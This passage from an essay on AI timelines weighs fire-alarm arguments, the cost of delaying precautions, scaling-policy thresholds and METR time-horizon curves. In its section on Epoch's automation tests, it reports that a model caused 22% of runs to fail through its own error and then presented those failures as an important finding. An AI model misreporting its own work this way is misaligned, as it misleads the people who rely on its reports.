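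Both of Russell's examples come with a date or a range of dates, so they show only that a distant danger can justify early work. If astronomers knew a deflection mission would take exactly 20 years, they could wait until 2049 to start. They would want to start at once if they had no idea how long the mission would take, which is closer to the situation with alignment. Russell guessed that superintelligence would arrive within his child's lifetime, meaning 70 or 80 years, and told the NZ Herald that he was probably wrong.

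The economist Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible* that Russell "has not made a remotely sufficient case for such a huge ask", since nobody knows even the rough outlines of such distant systems. Engineers can work out what to build from an asteroid's mass and path, but people who prepare for an unknown machine may prepare for the wrong one. This objection is somewhat weaker now than when Russell's book came out, because researchers can test safety methods on systems that do much of a software engineer's job. Those methods may still fail on more capable successors.

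### Why the curves don't supply a date

In his 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky attacks the obvious way to get a date, which is to extend a curve until it reaches a level that seems sufficient for human-like intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do roughly whatever people can.

One of his targets is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1988 that such AI would arrive in about 2010. Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He then extended a graph of computing power to predict when supercomputers would match that speed. They did so in 2008, two years earlier than he forecast, but AGI did not follow.

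Yudkowsky explains the failure by pointing to three unknowns: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need given that knowledge. In his view, only the first can be graphed neatly, and ignorance of either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast. Researchers have since made progress on one of those two. Whitfill and colleagues, for instance, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. But nobody knows how much effective compute transformative AI requires, so the trend still can't be used to work out the year it will arrive.

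He illustrates the difficulty with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Suppose that is exactly true, and that the cleverest person who wants to destroy the world has an IQ of 170. That person will be able to do it in 45 years if the required IQ is 200 today, or in 15 years if it is 180. Someone who knew the law but not the current required IQ would know exactly how fast the danger was growing, but not when it would become critical.

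The main forecast Yudkowsky was criticising, Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, fared much like Moravec's. Cotra compared the compute needed for transformative AI with several biological quantities. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that she found a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of her contested assumptions have held up, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. But she gave a spread of probabilities instead of a single year, and the early end of that spread now looks much better than her median.

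Yudkowsky's argument counts equally against people who use a chart to predict an imminent date. But in the dialogue he does recommend expressing ignorance as a probability distribution when no more precise model is available, as long as nobody mistakes the distribution for knowledge.

### The smoke-filled room

Many people would accept all this and still prefer to wait, assuming the danger will become obvious as it gets closer. Yudkowsky argued against that assumption in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence".

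Both he and his critic Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, start from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students did not report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10% of the time.

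Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so each acts calm while checking how the others react, and everyone sees a room full of calm people. He thinks a fire alarm helps mainly by creating common knowledge, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. People can then leave without looking foolish, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire.

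He predicts that nothing will play this role for AGI, partly because every milestone has two possible explanations. The victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 could have meant that AI had come a long way or that chess needed less intelligence than people had thought, and Yudkowsky believes it was mostly the latter. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be ones whose difficulty people have overestimated, so doubters will often have a point.

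Another reason is that experts judge the distance to AGI partly by how hard their own work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, since nobody pays leading researchers to do what has become easy. Yudkowsky recalls asking a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them ventured answers. They named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a computer can tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, the best score on the schemas was about 70%, up from 50% to 60%.

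Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger, but in *Beyond fire alarms* she denies that they are waiting for an alarm or need one. Even in fires, alarms do not reliably get people to act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting among actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. When a Woolworths store burned in 1979, the ten people who died were all in its restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

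She thinks societies usually build up a response to danger gradually. A few people raise a concern early and put up with looking silly, others investigate, and worry becomes more respectable as evidence accumulates. Scientists' concern about recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, began with a handful of people worried about particular experiments and led to the Asilomar conference on its risks. Concern about the ozone layer was already spreading when the US National Academy of Sciences backed the ozone-depletion hypothesis in 1976, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Even a signal as clear as the bombing of Hiroshima had not led Japan to surrender by the time the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

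Since 2017, concern about AI has spread from a small circle to laboratory chief scientists and US senators, without any single event settling the matter. This looks more like Grace's ratchet than a room of people frozen in their chairs. Yudkowsky's narrower prediction has also held up, because people still dispute what each new result means, and Pinker and others reject the alarm altogether.

Their remaining disagreement is about speed. Grace admits that the ratchet is not obviously up to the challenge. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the main treaty to protect the ozone layer, in 1987, 11 years after the Academy's report. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is a 43% chance it will arrive within 11 years.

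### What waiting costs

Suppose a protective measure takes L years to put in place. A government that starts now will have it in L years, and one that first waits d years for clearer evidence will have it in L + d years. Let T be the number of years until dangerous AI arrives. If T is less than L, the measure comes too late in either case. If T is more than L + d, it comes in time in either case. Waiting does harm only if the AI arrives in between:

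loss from waiting = B × P(L < T ≤ L + d)

P is the probability that the arrival falls in that window, and B is the benefit of having the measure in place when it does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes the date when AI gains some capability from the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how things turn out. Most protection has to be ready before that point, which may pass without anyone noticing, so the relevant arrival is not necessarily the launch of a particular model.

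To put numbers on P, assume that the hazard rate *h* never changes. At 5% a year, this is much like rolling a 20-sided die once a year until a 1 comes up. However many years have passed, the expected wait is still 20 more, so a long quiet spell gives no hint that the event is near or far. The probability of the window is then

P = e^(−hL) − e^(−h(L + d))

If a measure has a lead time of five years and AI arrives at a rate of 5% a year, the chance that AI has not arrived is e^(−0.25), or 78%, after five years and e^(−0.4), or 67%, after eight. The difference is 11 percentage points, so a government that waits three years before starting gives up 11% of the benefit. The table shows the share lost to a three-year wait at other rates and lead times.

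| Hazard rate per year | Median arrival | Measure takes 1 year | Measure takes 5 years | Measure takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| 5% | 14 years | 13% | 11% | 7% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 37% | 17% | 2% |
| 100% | 8 months | 35% | 0.6% | almost 0% |

If a safety measure takes five years to prepare, waiting to start creates a window in which AI could arrive before the measure is ready, though it would have been ready without the delay. The chance of AI arriving in that window is 5% if its annual chance of arriving is 2%, and 17% if its annual chance is 20%. People who disagree tenfold about timing therefore disagree only about threefold about the risk of waiting. A higher annual chance makes AI more likely to arrive in the window, but also more likely to arrive before the measure could have been ready at all. These effects partly cancel, and the risk of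 waiting never exceeds about 17%, whatever the annual chance. Someone who gives equal weight to annual chances of 2%, 5% and 20% can average the results and conclude that the risk is about 11%.

Not knowing the date is one reason to start early. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that not knowing when AI is coming is different from knowing that it is a long way off. If a government knew that AI would arrive in exactly 30 years and that protection took five years to put in place, it could wait 25 years and still be ready in time. If it knew only that AI had a 2% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival time would be similar, at 35 years, but waiting 25 years would lose about 36% of the benefit because AI might well come sooner.

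The calculation also shows why the dispute about fire alarms matters. It assumes that the wait ends after three years, with or without clearer evidence. A government that insists on a sign everyone accepts might wait forever if Yudkowsky is right that none will come. It would then lose the whole chance of having protection ready in time. For a measure that takes five years to prepare, that chance is 90% at a rate of 2%, 78% at 5% and 37% at 20%.

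But timing still matters, as the last row of the table shows. A rate of 100% a year means a 63% chance that AI arrives within 12 months, not a certainty. At that rate, waiting three years loses less than 1% of the benefit of a measure that takes five years, because the measure would almost certainly have come too late anyway. The same wait loses 35% of the benefit of a measure that takes one year.

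Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year lies between the last two rows. If that chance stayed the same every year, waiting three years to start would lose 9% of the benefit of a measure that takes five years, and 47% of the benefit of one that takes a year. Someone who agreed with him should put most of their effort into measures that take months, such as tighter security at the laboratories. Someone who shared his alarm but expected AI in 35 years would have more reason to train a generation of safety researchers.

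The calculation depends on B, which researchers can't infer from trends in capabilities. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. With a rate of 5% and a lead time of five years, waiting three years would add about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. That is a great deal if the catastrophe is human extinction. But if AI is harmless, or the measure doesn't work, B is zero and waiting does no harm. B may also grow during the wait if researchers learn how to design better protection, which is another form of Hanson's objection.

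### Does uncertainty make the danger more likely?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) accepts that AI will change the world but recommends "radical agnosticism" about how. He argues that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would lead to. He distrusts long chains of reasoning about extinction because destruction is easy to describe, while a complicated future that works is hard to imagine. He therefore thinks people who keep arguing about the future will talk themselves into pessimism. He considers extinction a distant possibility, as he does every other specific scenario.

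In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replied that Cowen was mistakenly inferring that because nobody has any idea what will happen, "it'll be fine". Alexander gives the example of astronomers seeing a 100-mile-long starship approaching Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, but they would not conclude that it was safe.

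Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and does not find one. Cowen might appeal to a base rate, since none of the major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone. But Alexander can get a base rate near 100% by choosing different cases, in which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out. Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a chance of about 1%. But anyone can make that chance look as small as they like by listing more harmless outcomes, just as they could with the starship by adding that its crew might be missionaries, traders or scientists.

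Alexander is right that uncertainty is not evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger either, and one of his remarks comes close to treating it as such. He writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule has the same weakness as counting scenarios, because the answer depends on which statements one picks. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" cannot all have a probability of 50%. Any estimate of the probability of extinction, including Alexander's 33%, has to rest on specific reasons to expect harm.

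Uncertainty about when AI will arrive is different from uncertainty about whether it will be dangerous. The first spreads the probability of arrival over many years, and some of that probability always falls within the period when waiting would be harmful. Uncertainty about the danger has no such effect, but is a reason to look for evidence about how AI systems behave and whether people can control them. An advocate who answers a sceptic's doubts about the danger by saying that nobody knows the future makes Cowen's mistake in reverse.

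Alexander's reply does not rebut another of Cowen's arguments. Cowen argues that halting AI would not keep the world as it is, though people who want a halt often assume it would, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. In his view, a society that rejects AI will face that upheaval without AI's help against other dangers. A slowdown could therefore raise some risks while lowering others, which would make B smaller or even negative. This counts against a halt much more than against safety research, and Cowen supports alignment work and has funded some of it.

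### What a false alarm costs

Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who often thinks about the campaign against nuclear power. He recalls that the activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries instead built many power stations that burned coal or gas, which have warmed the climate and killed far more people through air pollution than nuclear power has. The activists were responding to real accidents, but they did harm, partly because they did not consider the dangers of the alternative.

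The cost of a false alarm can be added to the calculation. Let C be the cost of a measure, including any benefits of AI that it delays, and let *q* be the chance that evidence which arrives during the wait will show the measure to be unnecessary. Waiting then saves *q* × C on average, so it is worth starting now only if

P × B > q × C

With P at 11% and *q* at 90%, the benefit has to be more than eight times the cost. A rule requiring companies to keep records of what their AI agents do could easily meet that standard, since the records would also help against ordinary hackers and software faults. A ten-year delay to every medicine AI might help discover would need a much larger benefit to justify it. The argument from trend can therefore support some measures and not others, even among people who agree about the hazard rate.

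The title of Alexander's essay refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's money to stake on each of a long series of bets. On an even-money bet with a 90% chance of winning, a gambler who follows the rule stakes 80% (0.9 − 0.1). One who stakes everything every time gets rich faster until the first loss, which leaves nothing to bet. By the same reasoning, a society should accept the risks of most new technologies, because it will survive its mistakes and can try again, but should be far more careful with a technology that could end it. Turning away from nuclear power did societies serious harm, for example, but they can still build reactors. This reasoning applies to AI only if AI puts everything at stake.

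False alarms also reduce credibility. Grace collected a month of social media posts from people who were ignoring fire alarms, including at an airport and a hospital. One person expected to sit through a real fire some day because the building's alarm went off so often. Supporters of the argument from trend risk the most credibility when they tie their alarm to a particular model or year. An undated warning avoids that risk, but critics complain that it never expires.

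Alarm without a date should fade slowly if transformative AI doesn't arrive. Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in annual hazard rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, and then ten years pass without transformative AI. This is much more likely if the rate is low, so Bayes' rule reduces the weight on 20% from a third to about 9%, and the average rate falls from 9% a year to just under 5%. But the risk added by delaying precautions falls less. If a measure takes five years to complete, waiting another three years to start it initially adds 11 percentage points to the chance that transformative AI arrives before it is finished, and still adds about 8 after the ten years. A decade without transformative AI would therefore be a good reason to be less alarmed, but not to cancel every precaution.

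The complaint that an undated warning gives no guidance is harder to answer. A minister who hears only that something may happen soon still does not know whether to spend money this year or next, or when to move from cheap measures to expensive ones.

### Thresholds in place of dates

One answer is for a company or government to decide in advance what steps it will take if AI passes a measured threshold, whenever that happens. Grace's essay suggests why this might work. People build a fire alarm and decide beforehand what everyone should do when it rings. Someone who promises to leave if the alarm rings doesn't look frightened when making the promise, and the promise later gives them a reason to leave, whether or not they seem brave.

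The best-known example is the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic can reach it in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly comes from AI.

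The company defines doubling as making two years' worth of progress in one. If compute and algorithms each used to improve threefold in a year, their combined effect was ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year. The company must also have sustained the old pace over at least three generations of models, and the new trend must seem likely to speed up progress further if it continues.

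Once its models pass the threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects and to log and analyse all critical activity in its AI development. It also plans to test the alignment of its models systematically and to publish the results with a review by at least one outside expert. For the industry, it recommends much stronger safeguards. Developers should be able to make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, that a company's own chief executive could not do so either, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic promises to meet this industry-wide standard only where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

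Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had previously pledged to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because executives saw no sense in binding themselves while competitors raced ahead. The company therefore removed its most demanding response as its models were approaching the threshold. Committing in advance guards against later reluctance to stop only if the company cannot easily withdraw the commitment.

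A measured threshold is much better than a vague warning, because outsiders can ask whether a company has crossed it and what the company did next. But it does not guarantee the agreement that Yudkowsky thought impossible. Anthropic (2026) had to clarify its definition in April after readers found the wording unclear. By November, when METR's estimate of the speed-up was close to two, Cotra and the company disagreed about whether it had already crossed the threshold.

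Thresholds do not remove the need to think about timing either. If a measure takes five years to prepare, developers have to cross the threshold for starting it at least five years before the danger arrives. This is harder when the threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. If the pace stays doubled, five years will bring as much progress as ten did before, so developers have to cross the threshold while the danger is still at least ten years away at the old pace. Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with milder responses, which would help with measures that take a long time to prepare.

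### Plans that do not depend on one timeline

The other answer is to choose plans that would work on several different timelines. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. That is still high enough that he thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time, but he also thinks a plan is bad if it relies on 2027 and has no fallback if progress takes longer. He has not yet seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

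The most detailed recent proposal is *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise Kokotajlo's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the delay is meant to allow about a decade to solve alignment, share out the benefits of AI and keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

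Under the slowdown described in Axios' *First look*, each side would be able to verify that the other was keeping to the deal, and companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo wants them to publish everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their safety work. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that, even with the slowdown, economic growth in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. If that is at all realistic, a slowdown would give up fewer of AI's benefits than Cowen fears, though it would also leave people very little time to adjust.

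If superintelligence would not have arrived before 2045 anyway, the limit in *AI 2040*, which allows it in 2040, would hold back very little. Countries would still pay for inspections and companies would still give up trade secrets, but they would lose few of the benefits of AI.

Fast timelines are a much bigger problem because the deal itself would take time to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union took about six years, from 1981 to 1987, to negotiate a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range nuclear missiles, including rules for inspecting each other's sites. If an AI treaty also took six years, the probability of it being ready in time would be 74% at a hazard rate of 5% a year and 30% at 20%. On Christiano's one-in-three chance per year, it would be only 9%. Negotiators might move faster if they were frightened enough, but there is little sign of that yet. Kokotajlo and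 his co-authors know the political obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," Kokotajlo told Axios.

The quickest parts of the plan would be useful on almost any timeline. METR examined Anthropic from the inside in only 11 weeks, and other laboratories could admit inspectors without waiting for a treaty. If inspectors published their findings, governments would also have a better idea of how much time they have for the slower parts.

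## Do rising curves show that transformative AI is near?

A government might plan around a 5% yearly chance of transformative AI. People who argue from the trend base much of their confidence in that figure on charts of AI progress. A rising curve could mislead them in three ways: it could flatten, it could measure something other than the ability to do real work, or the abilities it measures could keep growing without ever amounting to transformative AI.

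### Telling an exponential from a sigmoid

An exponential curve keeps doubling at a steady rate. A sigmoid starts out almost the same, but its growth slows as it approaches a ceiling. Suppose something starts at 1 and would double every year if nothing held it back. With a ceiling of K, the standard sigmoid, called the logistic function, has this height after n years:

height = K/(1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−n))

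| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After five years, the sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 is only 3% below the exponential. No measure of AI capability is that precise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Even after ten years, when the sigmoid is half as high as the exponential, a single estimate with an interval that wide could fit either curve. A long series of estimates would show the slowdown sooner, but still only after the curve had risen a good part of the way to its ceiling.

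METR doesn't fit a sigmoid to time horizons, partly because with only the left side of the curve to work from, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. For the same reason, an exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling a few doublings ahead. Anyone who expects the curve to continue needs a reason from outside the curve, such as growth in compute or in the number of researchers.

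### A predicted plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. In February they fitted two alternatives to METR's exponential, using METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

One is a single sigmoid. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, falls on 6 June 2025. Ge and colleagues don't state a ceiling, but a sigmoid of this kind always levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The models released on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve levels off at roughly 200 minutes.

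The other alternative splits capability into two parts that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is what it gains from training to think that way. Each part follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fitted model, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reasoning then kept the total rising, and it reaches its inflection point in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens unless researchers make another breakthrough of similar size.

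On the data that Ge and colleagues used, the single sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, a poor prediction for a model with a three-hour horizon matters far more than one for GPT-2, whose two-second horizon has almost no effect on the total. A single miss of 71 minutes on the newest of the 15 models would account for the exponential's entire error.

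Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair. They acknowledge that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their two-part model has more parameters. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than offer a rigorous one of their own.

Newer models have gone far beyond the single sigmoid's ceiling of 200 minutes. METR estimated 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, although the interval around that estimate included 200. For Opus 4.6, Cotra reports an interval starting at 5.3 hours (318 minutes). By then METR had changed its tasks, which raised its estimates for individual models by up to 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives 310 minutes, still just below that interval. The estimate for Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, nearly five times the original ceiling.

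The two-part model has also predicted horizons that are too short. It roughly follows METR's old growth rate until July 2026. At that rate, the best horizon would have grown from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes to a little under five hours in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The slowdown the model predicts from July is harder to check, because the best models had already passed the limit of METR's tasks. There are signs that growth continued. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on its results on one machine-learning task and information from Anthropic.

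If growth had passed its inflection point, horizons should be taking longer and longer to double. According to METR, they had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Those figures only cover models through late 2025, but they show growth speeding up in the period when the single sigmoid predicts a slowdown.

The forecasts failed, but the idea behind the two-part model could still be right. An apparent exponential may be a chain of sigmoids, in which each new technique starts to produce gains as the last one levels off. Growth would then depend on researchers finding new techniques. A gap between two techniques would delay transformative AI, perhaps by years, but only a ceiling that no later technique could raise would prevent it.

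### Benchmark hours and working hours

The time-horizon curve has kept rising, but it may exaggerate how much real work AI can do. In November 2026, Naam compared benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. METR has no reliable horizons for the newest models, so he used horizons estimated from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the same models at 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

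Naam also compared the companies' data with the best model available from any company on 1 September. The index implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for that model, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios put the horizons inside the companies at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

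OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates count only tasks that agents finished without human help. If the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the first group and 5.7 hours in the second, METR's formula converts these rates into approximate time horizons.

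| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are especially rough because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Even so, the 16-minute estimate is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, and the 80% horizon barely grew, as he says. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a pace of one doubling every five months. That 50% horizon was about a seventh of the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's data therefore look much worse for the benchmark trend at 80% success than at 50%.

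Naam answers several objections in an addendum, including one about impossible tasks. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make a method work when it can't. METR's tasks largely avoid this problem because people have completed most of them. If 10% of real tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The table shows how much impossible tasks would shorten a measured horizon if the log-odds of success fall by 0.5 with each doubling of task length.

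| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 15% | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| 18% | 24 | 1.9 |
| 20% | no horizon, however short the task | 2.0 |

If slightly more than 18% of the tasks were impossible, that would be enough to explain Naam's factor of 33. It would also explain why the 80% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon grew, since better agents still can't do impossible tasks. But unreliability on easy tasks would produce the same pattern. OpenAI could test which explanation is right by giving people a sample of the same tasks, because people would fail at the impossible ones too.

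Another objection is that the ECI is the wrong index for this purpose, but the choice of index probably explains only a small part of the factor of 33, which is five doublings. The ECI combines mathematics with software, and OpenAI's models are stronger in mathematics, so a horizon estimated from the overall score will be somewhat too long for software work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index, 170 on its mathematics version and 164 on its software version. The correction for software is therefore only two points, the same as the overall gap between Astra and its rival Fable 5.1.

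METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI contains more work than a two-hour task at METR. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human timings could make METR's horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

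OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices could account for some of the improvement. But the figures could also understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents more.

If horizons on real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks, a factor of 33, or about five doublings, only delays each milestone. The delay is 20 months if horizons double every four months, or almost three years if they double every seven. But if the 80% horizon on real work stays near 16 minutes, the benchmark curve is of very little use for predicting when companies will be able to leave AI unsupervised. Seven months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which is happening. Naam also has no comparable figures from Anthropic, which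 may be ahead of the other two, and he criticises the company for not publishing them.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, which maintains the ECI, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results against the standard they set for human employees. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

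They warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because models may meet the easier requirements first. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The first mistake was careless, but the second is worse because it would mislead a reader who trusted the report.

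*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although their ECI scores are almost equal. This gap is good evidence that the ECI misses something important about real work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

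The test results are compatible with continued progress on real work. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% within a month. Epoch has also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks once AI masters them keeps the test useful, but "none met the standard" then describes only the tasks that remain.

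Because of the all-or-nothing standard, people watching the economy for signs of transformative AI could see only small effects during years of steady improvement, and then see those effects grow quickly. A model that improves from 30% to 90% on a task saves little labour if a person still has to check and repair everything, while a further improvement from 90% to 100% lets the company hand the task over completely.

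### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Even a curve that measured real work perfectly could rise without showing that transformative AI is near. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) credits the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the first-step fallacy, the belief that AI research has been on a continuous path to human-like intelligence since its first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress towards the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The greatest height reached by a climbing monkey would rise with every taller tree, but extending that curve to the moon would not predict the date of a landing.

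Bar-Hillel's own work shows both the strength and the weakness of the objection. In 1960 he argued that computers would never produce high-quality translations without human help. His example was a child who finds his toy box in "the pen". A reader knows this must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A machine would need something like a universal encyclopaedia to work that out, and Bar-Hillel dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical".

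He was right that dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules would not be enough, so researchers were wrong to extrapolate from the translation programs of the 1950s. But language models now handle such sentences easily, because developers found a different method, training on enormous amounts of text, that supplies much of the missing knowledge. The first-step fallacy explains why progress with one method is poor evidence that the goal is near, but it doesn't rule out the discovery of a better method.

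Climbing trees doesn't help a monkey build a rocket, but AI that writes code and runs experiments can help researchers look for the next method. This makes current work more likely to lead to transformative AI, even if language models can't get there themselves. But AI may speed up only research that improves language models, and the missing idea may lie elsewhere.

### Expertise without much data

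Tadepalli identifies a more specific point where progress could stop. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that once AI surpasses people at AI research, matching top experts at virtually everything is one more milestone for AI researchers to reach. People with long timelines usually reject this assumption. They expect progress to depend on outside factors, such as how quickly anyone can collect data in other fields.

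The step might be hard because feedback is slower or rarer in some fields than in others. A computer can test code in seconds, so an AI can learn from millions of attempts. A cancer trial takes years to produce one result, and a central banker may face only one or two banking crises in a career. Even if an AI did machine-learning research ten times as fast as people do, patients would not respond to a drug any sooner.

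But people become good doctors and central bankers from far fewer examples than today's models need, so learning from scarce data is possible, and a superhuman AI researcher might discover how. Simulations and records of past decisions could also replace some new data. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear measures of success will hold AI back, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to enter the debate.

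A lack of data in medicine or economics would delay many of AI's benefits, and it might prevent superintelligence as usually defined, which requires outperforming people at virtually all cognitive tasks. But it would protect much less against harm. Hacking, one of the four dangerous skills Irving lists, gives an AI almost immediate feedback, because an attempt to break into a system either works or fails.

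### AI as a normal technology

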